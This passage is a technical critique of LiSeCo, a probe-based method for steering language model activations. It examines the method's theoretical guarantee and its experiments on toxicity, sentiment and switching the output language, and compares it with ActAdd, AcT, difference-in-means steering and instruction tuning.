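Correcting every layer makes the second condition easier to meet, because if the score leaves the safe range again after a correction, LiSeCo can bring it back at the next layer. If LiSeCo also corrects the last layer, only the unembedding comes between the final correction and the choice of a token. But the result then depends more on the last layer's probe, whose score still has to match the attribute.

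LiSeCo corrects the activations of the token the model is currently processing, but attention also draws on the uncorrected activations of the prompt, which may contain toxic material. Cheng and Amo Alonso observed that LiSeCo worked less well when the prompt already showed the unwanted attribute, and they recommend it more for preventing the attribute than for removing it. Attention to uncorrected tokens could plausibly explain this, though they did not isolate it as the cause.

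The correction also comes too late to change the text that the probe scores. A probe learns to estimate, from the last token's activation, whether the text up to that token is toxic, and that text already exists when LiSeCo corrects the activation. Suppose the prompt is an abusive comment and the probe correctly gives it a score of 0.98. The correction lowers the score to 0.01, but the comment is as abusive as before, so the new score is a worse estimate of its toxicity than the original.

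LiSeCo therefore assumes that a model will continue harmlessly if its activation looks as though the text so far was harmless. This is reasonable, since models tend to continue in the manner of the preceding text. However, the training labels describe past text, not the future text that this assumption is about.

Even if the correction limits the risk at each token, the risk for the whole text can be much higher. Suppose each new token had at most a 1% chance of making the text toxic. If these chances were independent, a text of 50 tokens could still turn toxic with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. No finite correction can reduce the risk to zero if the model samples from its full vocabulary, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero.

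### Lemma C.1

Cheng and Amo Alonso try to state a sufficient condition for all of this in Lemma C.1, in an appendix to the later version. Let a be an attribute scorer, which assigns a number to a text, and let A* be the set of permitted numbers, such as the interval from 0 to 0.1. The lemma supposes that the probe f_t at layer t satisfies

f_t(x) = a(ℓ_T(…ℓ_(t+1)(x)…)) for every x in ℝ^d.

In words, the probe's score f_t(x) equals the score a_t(x) that one would get by running all the remaining layers and scoring the result. According to the lemma, if only activations with f_t(x) in A* enter the next layer, the attribute scores make up exactly the set A*. This follows because f_t and a_t are the same function, so restricting the values of one restricts the values of the other.

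The condition is extremely strong for a linear probe. The probe's score depends only on the activation's component along W, so the final attribute would have to depend on that component alone. In GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 dimensions, the other 1,599 would have no effect on toxicity. Any two activations with the same logit would have to lead to equally toxic texts, whatever their subject, language or tone. The lemma also requires the equation to hold on all of ℝ^d, even arbitrarily far from any activation the model has ever produced. In the main text, Cheng and Amo Alonso mention only "reachable" points, which would be a more sensible requirement.

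If the condition held at every layer, it would also make most of LiSeCo unnecessary. Running layer t + 1 and then all the others is the same as running everything after layer t, so a_t(x) = a_(t+1)(ℓ_(t+1)(x)), and the lemma's condition would give

f_t(x) = f_(t+1)(ℓ_(t+1)(x)).

Each layer would then pass on the probe score unchanged. After one correction, all later probes would give permitted scores, so LiSeCo would not have to act on that token again. But when Cheng and Amo Alonso switched texts from English to Spanish, correcting roughly the last two-thirds of the layers worked much better than correcting any single one. The condition therefore fails in at least one of the tasks for which they propose the method.

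### One forward pass is not a text

The lemma's equation also leaves out much of text generation. The attribute scorer takes a text as input, but one run through the remaining layers produces only the activation used to choose a single token. Generating a text takes many such runs, and LiSeCo intervenes in each. The lemma's appendix labels the last layer's output "LM output" and passes it directly to the scorer.

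Defining a_t(x) as the function from the activation x to the score of the finished text could repair the equation, but this function also depends on the prompt, because attention draws on the earlier tokens. The same activation can lead to different continuations after different prompts, even though the probe always gives it the same score.

Whether a probe can satisfy the lemma's condition also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. If the model always takes the most probable token, each activation leads to one definite text. There are only countably many finite texts, so a_t can take only countably many values. A sigmoid probe with nonzero weights takes every value between 0 and 1, which is uncountably many. The probe therefore can't equal a_t at every point, so no linear probe of this kind satisfies the condition, however good its training data.

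With random sampling, this reason no longer makes the condition impossible, because a_t(x) can be defined as the probability that the finished text will be toxic, which can vary smoothly with x. A guarantee "in probability" would then have its ordinary meaning of a limit on how often toxic texts occur, and it would not rule out toxicity in any particular text.

### Inclusion instead of equality

Even if its condition holds, the lemma concludes too much. Restricting activations to the allowed region ensures that every attribute score lies in A*, but not that every number in A* occurs. In symbols, where a_t⁻¹(A*) is the set of activations whose attribute score lies in A*,

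a_t(a_t⁻¹(A*)) = A* ∩ im(a_t) ⊆ A*,

where im(a_t) is the set of all values that a_t takes. With a sigmoid and A* = [0, 0.1], for example, the score 0 never occurs. The gap is wider during actual use, because the model produces only some of the possible activations. If every activation had a score above 0.1 before the correction, all corrected scores would be exactly 0.1.

Inclusion is all that a user needs, since nobody requires the model to produce every permitted degree of toxicity. It also needs a weaker assumption. For an upper limit α, it is enough that

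f_t(x) ≤ α implies a_t(x) ≤ α

for the activations that actually occur after correction. The probe may overestimate toxicity, and it may be badly wrong about activations that never occur. It only has to avoid passing an activation that leads to text above the limit. If a_t depends on the prompt, the implication has to hold for each prompt that the model might receive.

This version of the lemma is almost trivial, but it shows which activations matter: those that LiSeCo leaves alone and those it has moved to the boundary. The usual validation accuracy covers neither group properly, because it counts mistakes in both directions around a score of 0.5 and is measured on uncorrected activations from finished texts. A more direct test is to generate text with the corrections in place and have an external scorer rate it.

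### Control or steering?

Cheng and Amo Alonso insist that LiSeCo controls activations rather than just steering them. They use "steering" to mean pushing an activation towards a better region, with a push that may be too weak or unnecessary, and "control" to mean measuring the activation and bringing it into a region the user has specified. The distinction is sound by this standard, because fixed steering can leave an activation far outside the allowed region and LiSeCo can't. LiSeCo is also a feedback method, since the size of each correction depends on a measurement.

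However, the user wants to control the text, which LiSeCo doesn't measure. Cooling the air around a thermometer can keep its reading at exactly 20 degrees. This may also cool the room, but how much depends on the draughts and the size of the room. Similarly, LiSeCo changes something the model uses, so an effect on the text is likely, but the guarantee covers only the probe's score.

Cheng and Amo Alonso largely concede this. They describe the conditions for carrying the guarantee over to text as strong assumptions that rarely hold in practice, and they switch from "control" to "reliable steering" when they discuss the output. They report that the unwanted attribute became rarer as α fell, but not at a rate equal to α. Outside the language task, even extreme thresholds did not remove the attribute completely. They suggest that a concept can be linearly decodable without being exactly controllable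 along the same direction. The word "control" is justified for the probe's score, but the paper's title applies it to language generation, where the evidence so far supports only steering.

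## Toxicity and sentiment: what the experiments show

Cheng and Amo Alonso tested whether limiting the probe's score with LiSeCo makes text less toxic or less negative in tone. They used three open models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2b.

### Probes, prompts and scorers

The toxicity probes were trained on about 24,000 online comments, with another 6,000 held back for validation. The sentiment probes were trained to distinguish negative texts from all others, using film reviews, tweets, and customer reviews from Yelp and Amazon. Validation accuracy was near 90% for toxicity and 80% for sentiment. Training took about two minutes per layer, and on Llama, toxicity probes trained on as few as 250 comments were nearly as accurate.

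During generation, LiSeCo corrected activations from layer 8 onward, a choice based mainly on the language-switching experiments. The models generated continuations of up to 100 tokens, which a toxicity or sentiment scorer then rated.

The toxicity prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings taken from web pages. When Skifstad and colleagues gave models 1,000 random prompts from this collection, only 4.2% of Gemma-2-2B's continuations and 5.1% of Llama-3-8B's were toxic. A random sample of 170 prompts would therefore produce only about seven to nine toxic continuations to correct.

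Cheng and Amo Alonso avoided this problem by balancing the test sets. They let each model continue the prompts without correction, then chose equal numbers of prompts with toxic and with harmless continuations. The toxicity sets contain 160 to 186 prompts, depending on the model, so 80 to 93 of them would lead to toxic text without LiSeCo. This starting rate of 50% is about ten times the rate for random prompts.

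### Probe scores and text can move separately

The corrected activations scored within the requested ranges, as the theorem guarantees. An older experiment, by Cheng and colleagues in 2024, is more informative about whether the probe's score matters. They also applied probes to instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow requests, and asked them to avoid harmful content. The probe scores fell less than with LiSeCo or ActAdd, yet the instruction-tuned models had the best combination of low toxicity and natural text. A large fall in the probe's score is therefore not necessary for harmless text. The comparison is imperfect because the probes' input also included the instructions, which contain words like "harmful" and "prejudiced".

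The same study compared probe scores with the ratings of an external toxicity classifier. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put all texts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was 0.38 for Mistral, 0.20 for Llama and 0.06 for Pythia-6.9B, a model that the later version dropped. Mistral was also the model where the threshold capped the share of toxic text, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that better probes give better performance. "Better" must mean something other than validation accuracy, because Pythia's probes had the highest average accuracy (89.6%) and Mistral's the lowest (86.0%). These differences are too small to show that less accurate probes agree more with the classifier, but accuracy on labelled comments did not predict how well a probe would agree with it on generated text.

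### What happens as the threshold falls

In the later experiments, the share of toxic or negative text fell steadily as α decreased, though it did not equal α or reach zero. This is the best evidence that LiSeCo does more than change a probe's reading. The paper plots the shares without stating their values, so we can't precisely compare α with the frequency of toxic text.

The whole distribution of sentiment scores shifted gradually towards less negative text, whereas most continuations scored either very high or very low for toxicity at every threshold α. Lowering α moved more of them from the high-toxicity group to the low one, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't make each text 30% toxic. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that this is because the training labels also cluster at the two extremes.

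One prompt from the 2024 experiments gives an idea of what the correction does to the content. It begins "Every Monday we publish the most unbelievable stories", and Llama continued it with a footballer whom the authorities had banned for life:

| Threshold | Reason for the ban |
|---|---|
| No correction | biting an opponent |
| 0.3 | a tackle that broke the referee's leg |
| 0.1 | a tackle that was not even a foul |
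| 0.01 | none given |

The story becomes milder at each step while the topic stays the same. In the later experiments, which left the early layers uncorrected, Llama's output at 0.01 no longer mentioned football and contained an invitation for readers to send in their own stories. Gemma's output changed from a story about a teacher charged with sexual assault to one about a man who stole a cow and tried to sell it as his pet dog. These examples are illustrative rather than typical, since Cheng and colleagues say they chose the prompt because its continuations were mostly benign.

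### Comparison with instructions, ActAdd and AcT

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared LiSeCo with instruction-tuned versions of the same models, with ActAdd and with AcT. They plot the results alongside perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, but again don't state the toxicity and sentiment values. The clearest result they describe in words is from 2024, when LiSeCo with a threshold of 0.01 reduced toxicity on Llama about as much as instruction tuning did. That is a good result for a method that doesn't change the model's weights, since instruction tuning requires extensive further training.

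ActAdd did badly in the 2024 version, but Cheng and colleagues had tried only strengths of 3, 9 and 15, all of which produced strings of repeated tokens. The later version added 0.01, 0.1 and 1, which makes the comparison fairer. It reports repeated tokens at every strength from 1 upward, yet names 1, applied at layer 15, as the best setting. The sample texts at that setting are clumsy but mostly readable. For sentiment, it lists the steering prompts as going from "optimism" to "despair", which would make the text more negative. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the toxicity pair goes from "toxicity" to "kindness", but if the code used the same order, ActAdd was steering sentiment in the wrong direction.

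AcT ran at its full strength of 1 in the examples, which is the natural choice because Rodríguez and colleagues intend the method to work without tuning.

Perplexity is also a poor measure of quality when a method can break the text completely. Text like "kindnesses kindnesses kindnesses" is very predictable, so its perplexity is low. In 2024 Cheng and colleagues found no correlation between perplexity and human ratings in a sample of 500 continuations, and they relied on the ratings instead. They rated the texts themselves, but without knowing which method had produced each one. With LiSeCo at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01, Mistral's continuation of the "unbelievable stories" prompt also degenerated, into a long run of quotation marks. The later version's samples for the same prompt are fluent.

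Skifstad and colleagues tuned several of the competing methods, including Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), for low toxicity and varied wording. They then measured the side effects on perplexity and on accuracy in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B: toxic texts | Perplexity | MMLU | Llama-3-8B: toxic texts | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
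| No steering | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% | 5.14% | 6.74 | 66.0% |
| ITI | 0.96% | 10.24 | 50.1% | 0.64% | 9.39 | 62.1% |
| ActAdd | 1.10% | 11.42 | 35.8% | 0.56% | 12.56 | 47.8% |
| AcT, slope fixed at 1 | 0.50% | 8.70 | 54.6% | 0.72% | 7.92 | 66.1% |
| AcT, fitted slopes | 0.92% | 8.77 | 54.4% | 1.04% | 7.46 | 67.0% |

ActAdd lowered both models' scores by more than 18 points on an exam unrelated to toxicity. LiSeCo's threshold should prevent this kind of damage. However, AcT reduced toxicity by a similar amount and left the exam scores almost unchanged, so a method can avoid this damage without using a probe to determine when to intervene. Skifstad and colleagues criticise LiSeCo for large perturbations that degrade performance, but they did not include it in these tests.

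### Continuations that were already safe

Cheng and Amo Alonso separately examined the prompts whose uncorrected continuations were harmless. According to their plots, LiSeCo preserved the safety and naturalness of these texts. Instruction prompting and ActAdd made them less natural, as did AcT to a lesser extent.

This result matters more when toxic texts are rare than it does on the balanced test sets. Suppose a method leaves 20% of would-be toxic texts toxic and turns 1% of harmless ones toxic. On a balanced set, the share of toxic texts falls from 50% to 10.5%, and nearly all of those are texts the method failed to correct. If only 5% of texts would be toxic without the method, the share with it is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.95%, and almost half of those are texts the method made toxic.

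LiSeCo checks each token separately at each layer and never classifies the whole text. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore simplify when they attribute the good result to LiSeCo abstaining when a generation is already classified as safe. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so correcting from layer 8 onward means about 2,400 checks for 100 tokens. If the probes wrongly flagged just 1% of the activations in a harmless text, LiSeCo would make about 24 corrections. With α = 0.01, a probe wrongly flags a harmless activation whenever it estimates the chance of toxicity at more than 1%. The good result on harmless texts is probably due both to many corrections being small and to LiSeCo sometimes making none.

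### How far to trust the results

In the later version, the same scorer labelled the probes' training data and judged the generated text, a weakness the 2024 experiments largely avoided. (For sentiment, the paper also describes converting star ratings into labels, so human judgments may have played some part.) If the toxicity scorer rates friendly swearing as toxic but polite contempt as harmless, the probe will learn the same mistakes, and the evaluation will count them as successes. This setup is reasonable for controlling that scorer's ratings, but it gives weaker evidence of what readers would find toxic. In 2024 the probes were trained on human labels, and a classifier trained on Twitter data scored the generated text. The low correlations above come from that more independent test.

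The way the test sets were chosen also tends to exaggerate the reduction. A prompt that leads to toxic text 30% of the time enters the toxic half of the test set only if its uncorrected continuation happened to be toxic. Any intervention that changes the continuation, even at random, then has a good chance of making it harmless. The opposite can happen in the harmless half, but less often, since most prompts rarely lead to toxicity. A correction of the same length in a random direction would show how large this effect is, but none of the baselines does this. The effect seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since toxicity falls steadily with α and the distribution of sentiment shifts. But larger corrections also change more of the text, so the steady fall alone can't rule that out.

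The small samples also limit precision. If 10% of the continuations for 160 prompts are toxic, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points. Even zero toxic texts would be compatible with a true rate of almost 2%, so these tests could not confirm that a threshold of 0.01 keeps toxicity below 1%. Comparisons between thresholds are more reliable because every threshold is tested on the same prompts.

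All three models are small by current standards and date from 2023 and 2024. The main experiments also steer base models, which continue a text, whereas most people use models that have been trained to avoid toxic replies. The experiments don't show whether LiSeCo would have less to correct in such models, or whether the remaining failures would be the ones hardest to detect with a linear probe.

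LiSeCo has a weaker effect on prompts that already show the unwanted attribute, which is the limitation most likely to matter in practice. RealToxicityPrompts includes a toxicity score for each prompt, so one could split the results by prompt toxicity. An average over all prompts may understate how well LiSeCo keeps a harmless conversation from turning abusive and overstate how well it produces civil answers to abusive messages.

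## Switching the output language: a test with a clear outcome

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested whether LiSeCo could make models continue English prompts in Spanish, because people rarely disagree about a text's language the way they often do about its toxicity. Language control is also useful in practice because even strong models sometimes drift into English or another widely used language when writing long texts in a less common one.

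### Why language is a favourable case

Cheng and Amo Alonso trained the probes on about 2,000 parallel English and Spanish sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks. The sentences cover the same subjects in both languages, so a probe can't use the topic to tell the languages apart. Validation accuracy reached nearly 100% in the middle layers, compared with about 90% for toxicity. The labels were the true languages of the sentences, and a separate classifier that recognises twenty languages classified the output, so the probes and the evaluation were less likely to share mistakes than in the toxicity experiments.

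Models seldom switch between English and Spanish on their own, so the 100 test prompts in each language also didn't need to be selected by outcome. If an English prompt gets a Spanish continuation, the correction almost certainly caused the switch.

### Results for English to Spanish

In the best setting, LiSeCo kept the probe's probability of English at or below 0.005. The classifier's average probability that the continuations were Spanish was then 0.987 for Llama, 0.988 for Mistral and 0.913 for Gemma. For Llama and Mistral, the standard error was 0.0002. A single English continuation among 200 would have raised it to about 0.005, so every continuation from these two models seems to have been in Spanish, and 0.987 seems to be about the highest probability this classifier gives. By varying α, Cheng and Amo Alonso could move the share of English texts all the way from 0 to 1, but they could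 not cover the full range for toxicity or sentiment.

Gemma scored lower partly because it switched to Spanish more slowly. Given the opening "This flight is not the only option if you want", Llama continued in Spanish from the first word. Gemma wrote a sentence in English about flying from San Francisco to Honolulu, then switched halfway through the next one, with "You can also take a vuelo de avión". The classifier rates the whole continuation, so an English beginning can lower the score of a text that ends in good Spanish.

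LiSeCo produced more Spanish than ActAdd, AcT or instruction-tuned models asked to continue in Spanish, and its texts had the lowest perplexity. ActAdd was a weak baseline here because its steering vector came from only two words, "hello" and "hola".

### Which layers to correct

Cheng and Amo Alonso also compared corrections at different layers. The table gives the average probability of Spanish, followed by perplexity under another language model, Qwen-2.5-3B.

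| Corrected layers | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 / 10.6 | 0.456 / 10.2 | 0.467 / 16.2 |
| Middle only | 0.783 / 9.0 | 0.456 / 11.1 | 0.574 / 8.6 |
| Last only | 0.400 / 8.6 | 0.446 / 10.6 | 0.416 / 7.8 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 / 14.1 | 0.456 / 10.7 | 0.763 / 19.5 |
| All from layer 8 | 0.987 / 11.0 | 0.919 / 10.6 | 0.988 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.987 / 21.5 | 0.964 / 10.4 | 0.975 / 41.8 |

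The low values are easy to misread because the comparison has no row for uncorrected models. If half of the prompts were in Spanish, as in the main test set, a correction with no effect would score about 0.5. Gemma's score is 0.456 in three different rows, with the same standard error, probably because those corrections left the language of nearly every text unchanged. If so, correcting Llama's middle layer switched the output language for only about 60% of the English prompts, and correcting its last layer switched it for almost none.

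After a correction at the last layer, the probe's score is permitted, and only the unembedding remains before the model chooses a token. Yet most of the texts were not in Spanish, whatever the mix of prompts. So even for language, a permitted score at the last layer doesn't ensure the intended output. Corrections at many layers may work better because they repeatedly undo what later layers rebuild from the English prompt, though this experiment can't confirm that explanation.

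Correcting the early layers as well doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's, without producing more Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso suggest that these layers are still building a representation of the input, and they recommend correcting roughly the last two-thirds. In Gemma, however, correcting all layers gave more Spanish and slightly lower perplexity. The perplexities in the upper rows are harder to interpret because those texts contain much more English.

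### Poems, parliamentary speech and code

Cheng and Amo Alonso then tested the same probes and threshold on kinds of text that were not in the probes' training data. They used 100 English prompts of each kind and again measured the average probability of Spanish.

| Source of the prompts | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 0.987 | 0.913 | 0.988 |
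| Poems | 0.987 | 0.816 | 0.989 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.986 | 0.607 | 0.986 |
| Code | 0.889 | 0.287 | 0.931 |

Poems and speeches made no difference to Llama's and Mistral's scores, which fell somewhat on code. But code is a poor test of language because its keywords are in English everywhere. For example, Llama continued a short list of numbers with Python code whose comments and variable names were in Spanish. A classifier may give such text a mediocre score even though a Spanish programmer would find it acceptable.

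Gemma's failures were real, and it often wrote in another Romance language, such as French or Portuguese. For the same list of numbers, it wrote Python code with Portuguese comments.

A probe trained to separate English from Spanish divides the whole activation space in two, so French, Portuguese and every other language also fall on one side or the other. Suppose activations have two entries, and typical ones are (3, 1) for English, (−3, 1) for Spanish and (−3, 3) for Portuguese. English and Spanish differ only in the first entry, so a probe trained on them ignores the second and might have weights W = (2, 0). With α = 0.005, the highest permitted logit is −5.293, and LiSeCo moves the English activation (3, 1) to (−2.65, 1), close to Spanish. But if an activation for English code starts at (3, 3), LiSeCo moves it to (−2.65, 3), close to Portuguese. The probe assigns both corrected activations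 the same 0.005 probability of being English.

This would explain why the drift depends on the kind of text. LiSeCo changes only the component along W, so the other components of the prompt's activation determine where in the allowed region it ends up. Steering directions for languages of the same family also cluster together, as Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues found in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of steering methods across 32 languages.

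A probe trained on Spanish against a mixture of all other languages would help, and the correction formula would stay the same. But a single flat boundary may not separate Spanish from all the others. A softmax probe is more flexible because it computes a separate weighted sum for each language and converts the sums into probabilities. The region where Spanish has at least a given probability is still convex, so there is exactly one shortest correction, but finding it generally takes a numerical search. Michaelov and colleagues start from a probe of this kind but reduce it to two languages so they can use LiSeCo's formula.

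### Eight models and a joint measure

Michaelov and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which the text also had to be fluent and make sense. They used XStoryCloze, a collection of very short stories translated into several languages. Each story has a plausible and an implausible last sentence. The model receives a story without its last sentence, and the steering method has to make it write one in a different language, with no instruction to switch.

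An ending counts as a success only if it passes three checks:

- A language classifier has to give the target language the highest probability.
- The ending has to be closer in meaning to the plausible reference ending than to the implausible one. Michaelov and colleagues measure this with LaBSE, a model that represents sentences from many languages as vectors.
- Its log-perplexity in the target language must be no more than two standard deviations above the average for unsteered text in that language.

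They call the combination adhered coherence. They compute perplexity from simple statistics of word sequences rather than with another neural model, because neural models tend to rate repetitive text too favourably. This avoids a problem with the perplexities in the toxicity experiments. The check on meaning is rather weak, however, because a fluent sentence unrelated to the story would probably be closer to the plausible ending about half of the time. An average of 0.5 would therefore not be impressive.

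Michaelov and colleagues trained the probes on 997 sentences in each language. To choose the settings, they first ran LiSeCo, ActAdd and difference-in-means steering on Llama 3.2 1B with English, Spanish and Hindi. Difference-in-means worked best at strength 1 in a single layer from the final third. LiSeCo worked best with a very low threshold at all or most layers, whereas Cheng and Amo Alonso advise leaving the early layers alone. However, early corrections may harm a whole passage more than a single sentence, and the fluency check only rules out unusually high perplexity.

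The main comparison covered eight models and twelve language pairs, with 1,512 new stories for each pair. It included Chinese, which had not been used to choose the settings.

| Better method overall | Models |
|---|---|
| LiSeCo | BLOOM 7.1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Tiny Aya |
| No clear difference | Qwen 3 8B |
| Difference-in-means | EuroLLM 9B, Gemma 3 1B |

LiSeCo outperformed difference-in-means on the same five models when it used one threshold for all of them, even though difference-in-means had the best layer chosen separately for each model. Michaelov and colleagues picked the shared threshold after trying five values on every model, but it would still give a user with a new model a good default, which is a practical advantage.

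### Why one direction works and the other does not

The averages hide large differences between language pairs. On EuroLLM, LiSeCo could switch every language to English, but it could switch English only to Spanish, and it failed between the other languages. The pattern was milder on Gemma 3. With Hindi as the target, difference-in-means did better on Qwen 3 and LiSeCo did better on the Llama models.

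Michaelov and colleagues suggest that poor probes may be responsible, either because they separate the languages badly or because the model doesn't use the direction they found. This explanation seems incomplete, because switching either way uses the same probe, with only the permitted range reversed. If the model ignored the direction W, switching from Hindi to English should also fail, not just switching from English to Hindi.

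Their other explanation fits the asymmetry better. English dominates the training data of most models and may occupy much of the activation space, so a boundary between English and Hindi might mostly separate English from everything else. Crossing it towards English leads to English, but crossing it the other way could lead to any of the model's other languages, such as the Portuguese in Gemma's comments. A model might also understand Hindi well enough to continue a Hindi story in English but be too weak in Hindi to write a good ending in it.

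The failed endings should be in a third language if the allowed region contains unseen languages, in English if the direction is unused, and in bad Hindi if the model's language skills are weak. The language classifier already labels every ending, so counting the labels would help tell these explanations apart.

### The probe's direction across 32 languages

The result may depend on the choice of English and Spanish. Gurgurov and colleagues tested a probe's direction on many more languages, though with fixed steering rather than LiSeCo. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a given target language. Their score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of the share of answers in the target language and the relevance of the answers as judged by another model, so it is low if either is low.

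| Target language | Asking in English for the language | Difference-in-means | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4 | 97.6 | 92.3 |
| French | 66.8 | 96.4 | 89.7 |
| Spanish | 74.7 | 94.7 | 78.7 |
| Hindi | 52.5 | 90.5 | 13.4 |
| Ukrainian | 67.3 | 92.9 | 13.5 |
| Greek | 82.3 | 88.4 | 9.0 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 8.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 67.7 | 84.5 | 48.6 |

Steering along the probe's direction works well for Spanish, French and Chinese but hardly at all for Hindi, Ukrainian or Greek. The probes are unlikely to have failed because they hadn't seen these languages, since Gurgurov and colleagues trained each probe on its target language against a mixture of others. Too little data is also an unlikely cause, since each class had 100,000 samples. The model can write Hindi and Greek, since it does so when steered along the difference-in-means direction. For Swahili, however,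 steering along either direction did much worse than simply asking the model to write in Swahili.

These results show that good performance on one pair of languages is weak evidence about another pair, even on the same model. They don't show that LiSeCo would fail for Hindi. LiSeCo adjusts the strength to each activation and can correct many layers, and in the experiments by Michaelov and colleagues it did better than difference-in-means for Hindi on closely related Llama models.

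### Does the nearest point keep the meaning?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that LiSeCo's correction should not damage meaning, even though its probe takes no account of it. Their argument relies on the semantic hub hypothesis, which Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) and which holds that models represent inputs with similar meanings close together, even across languages. Wu and colleagues found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar activations in the intermediate layers.

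Let x be the activation of an English sentence, y that of its Spanish translation and u that of an unrelated Spanish sentence. Michaelov and colleagues write the hypothesis as

sim(x, y) > sim(x, u),

where sim is some measure of similarity. They conclude that the nearest point in the Spanish region preserves the meaning, so that the smallest correction into that region is all one needs.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the inequality alone. The inequality compares activations of actual sentences, but the nearest point in a half-space lies on its boundary and may not be the activation of any sentence. Suppose x is at (0, 0) and the allowed region consists of all points whose first entry is at most −1. The translation is at (−1, 3) and the unrelated sentence is at (−3.5, 0), so the translation is closer to x (3.16 away, against 3.5). LiSeCo moves x to (−1, 0), which is 3 from the translation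 but 2.5 from the unrelated sentence.

This reversal can't happen if the two Spanish sentences have the same logit. Moving x along W then changes its squared distance to both by the same amount, so the closer one stays closer. Logits within a class should vary less for a language probe than for a toxicity probe, since a sentence about trains is no less Spanish than one about food. But even a highly accurate probe can give two Spanish sentences different logits. It would classify both as Spanish if their probabilities of English were 0.001 and 0.00001, although their logits would differ by 4.6.

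How nearness is measured also matters. LiSeCo minimises Euclidean distance, whereas sim can be any measure. Cosine similarity, a common choice, compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It ranks (10, 1) as more similar to (1, 0) than (1, 1) is, but (10, 1) is about nine times as far away in Euclidean distance. If all activations at a layer had the same length, the two measures would always agree on which sentence is closer, so the mismatch is probably small when lengths vary little.

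Wu and colleagues' evidence also concerns the intermediate layers, while LiSeCo performed best in this task when it corrected all or most layers. Michaelov and colleagues themselves cite research finding that activations are more specific to the input language in early layers and to the output language in late ones, so the activations for a text and its translation may not be particularly close in those layers.

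The meaning might survive for a simpler reason. LiSeCo leaves the parts of the activation at right angles to W unchanged, so if the model represents meaning mostly in those parts, the correction will do little harm whether or not it stops at the nearest safe point. Fixed steering along W also leaves those parts unchanged, so this argument supports the choice of direction more than the choice of the smallest step.

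### Thresholds of one in a hundred million

The most successful corrections were large. In the first experiments, the best thresholds were the lowest that Michaelov and colleagues tried, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. They then extended the range down to 10⁻⁸, and the lowest value was again the best for most models. The exceptions were Llama 3.1 8B, which did best at 10⁻⁵, and Llama 3.2 3B, which did best at 10⁻⁶. Even lower thresholds might have done better.

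At α = 10⁻⁸, the permitted logit for the source language is −18.4. An activation with a logit of 5 has to move more than three times as far as it would for α = 0.1, where the permitted logit is −2.2. The formula that Michaelov and colleagues published has a sign error, which here would set the target at +18.4 and keep the text in the source language.

A probe trained on about 1,000 sentences per language can't reliably estimate a probability as small as one in a hundred million, so in this experiment α effectively set the strength of the correction. If ordinary text in the target language scores above such a low threshold, LiSeCo no longer abstains when the model is already writing in the right language.

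## How probe calibration limits the threshold

Cheng and Amo Alonso got their best results for toxicity, sentiment and language with a threshold of 0.005. A user would probably read this number as a risk of at most one toxic text in 200, which is right only if the probe is calibrated at very low scores on the kind of text the model handles in use, and if a score still means the same thing after LiSeCo has moved the activation. Recalibrating the probe can fix many errors on ordinary activations, but it can't show what a score means after a correction.

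### Overconfident probes

Suppose the true log-odds are always half the probe's logit. A score of 0.005 corresponds to a logit of −5.29, so the true log-odds are −2.65 and the true probability is 6.6%. The relative error grows as the threshold falls:

| Threshold | True probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 2.5 |
| 0.005 | 6.6% | 13 |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 99 |

To get a true probability of 0.5%, the user would have to set the threshold at 0.000025. For an activation with a logit of 5, the correction would then be about 50% longer than with a threshold of 0.005.

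It is unclear how common such errors are in activation probes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. They used about 8,000 synthetic training examples and tested the probes on six other datasets, where the share of high-stakes conversations was mostly higher than the probes' scores implied. The probes did worst on mental health texts and medical dialogues, although the test set of dialogues had only 86 examples. An overconfident probe gives low scores that are too low and high scores that are too high, whereas these probes' scores were mostly too low. At a low threshold, both errors are dangerous because scores near it understate the true probability.

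*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which uses a probe to set how strongly each token is steered away from toxicity, reports a better result. It found the probe well calibrated on held-out comments, and temperature scaling brought no meaningful improvement. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test a threshold like 0.005. The calibration error was computed over 15 bins, and if they were equally wide, the lowest one covered all scores from 0 to 0.067. If comments scored 0.005 were actually toxic 5% of the time, that would add at most 0.045 to the average error.

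### What graded labels fix

LiSeCo's training gives some protection against an overconfident probe. Cheng and Amo Alonso label each toxicity or sentiment text with the scoring function's output, a number between 0 and 1, and train the probe to match it. They explain in a footnote that they want the probe calibrated to the scoring function, not just to binary labels.

Binary labels can reward ever longer weights. With a label y between 0 and 1, however, the cross-entropy is

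−y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

and it is smallest at p = y. For a comment with label 0.9, a score of 0.9 costs 0.33, while a score of 0.999 costs 0.69. Overshooting is therefore expensive even if the probe can separate the training texts perfectly.

But most toxicity labels were close to 0 or 1, so they worked almost like binary labels. This is possibly because the scorer had been trained on comments from the Jigsaw collection, which also supplied the probes' training texts, and classifiers tend to be most confident about examples they were trained on. The language labels were not graded.

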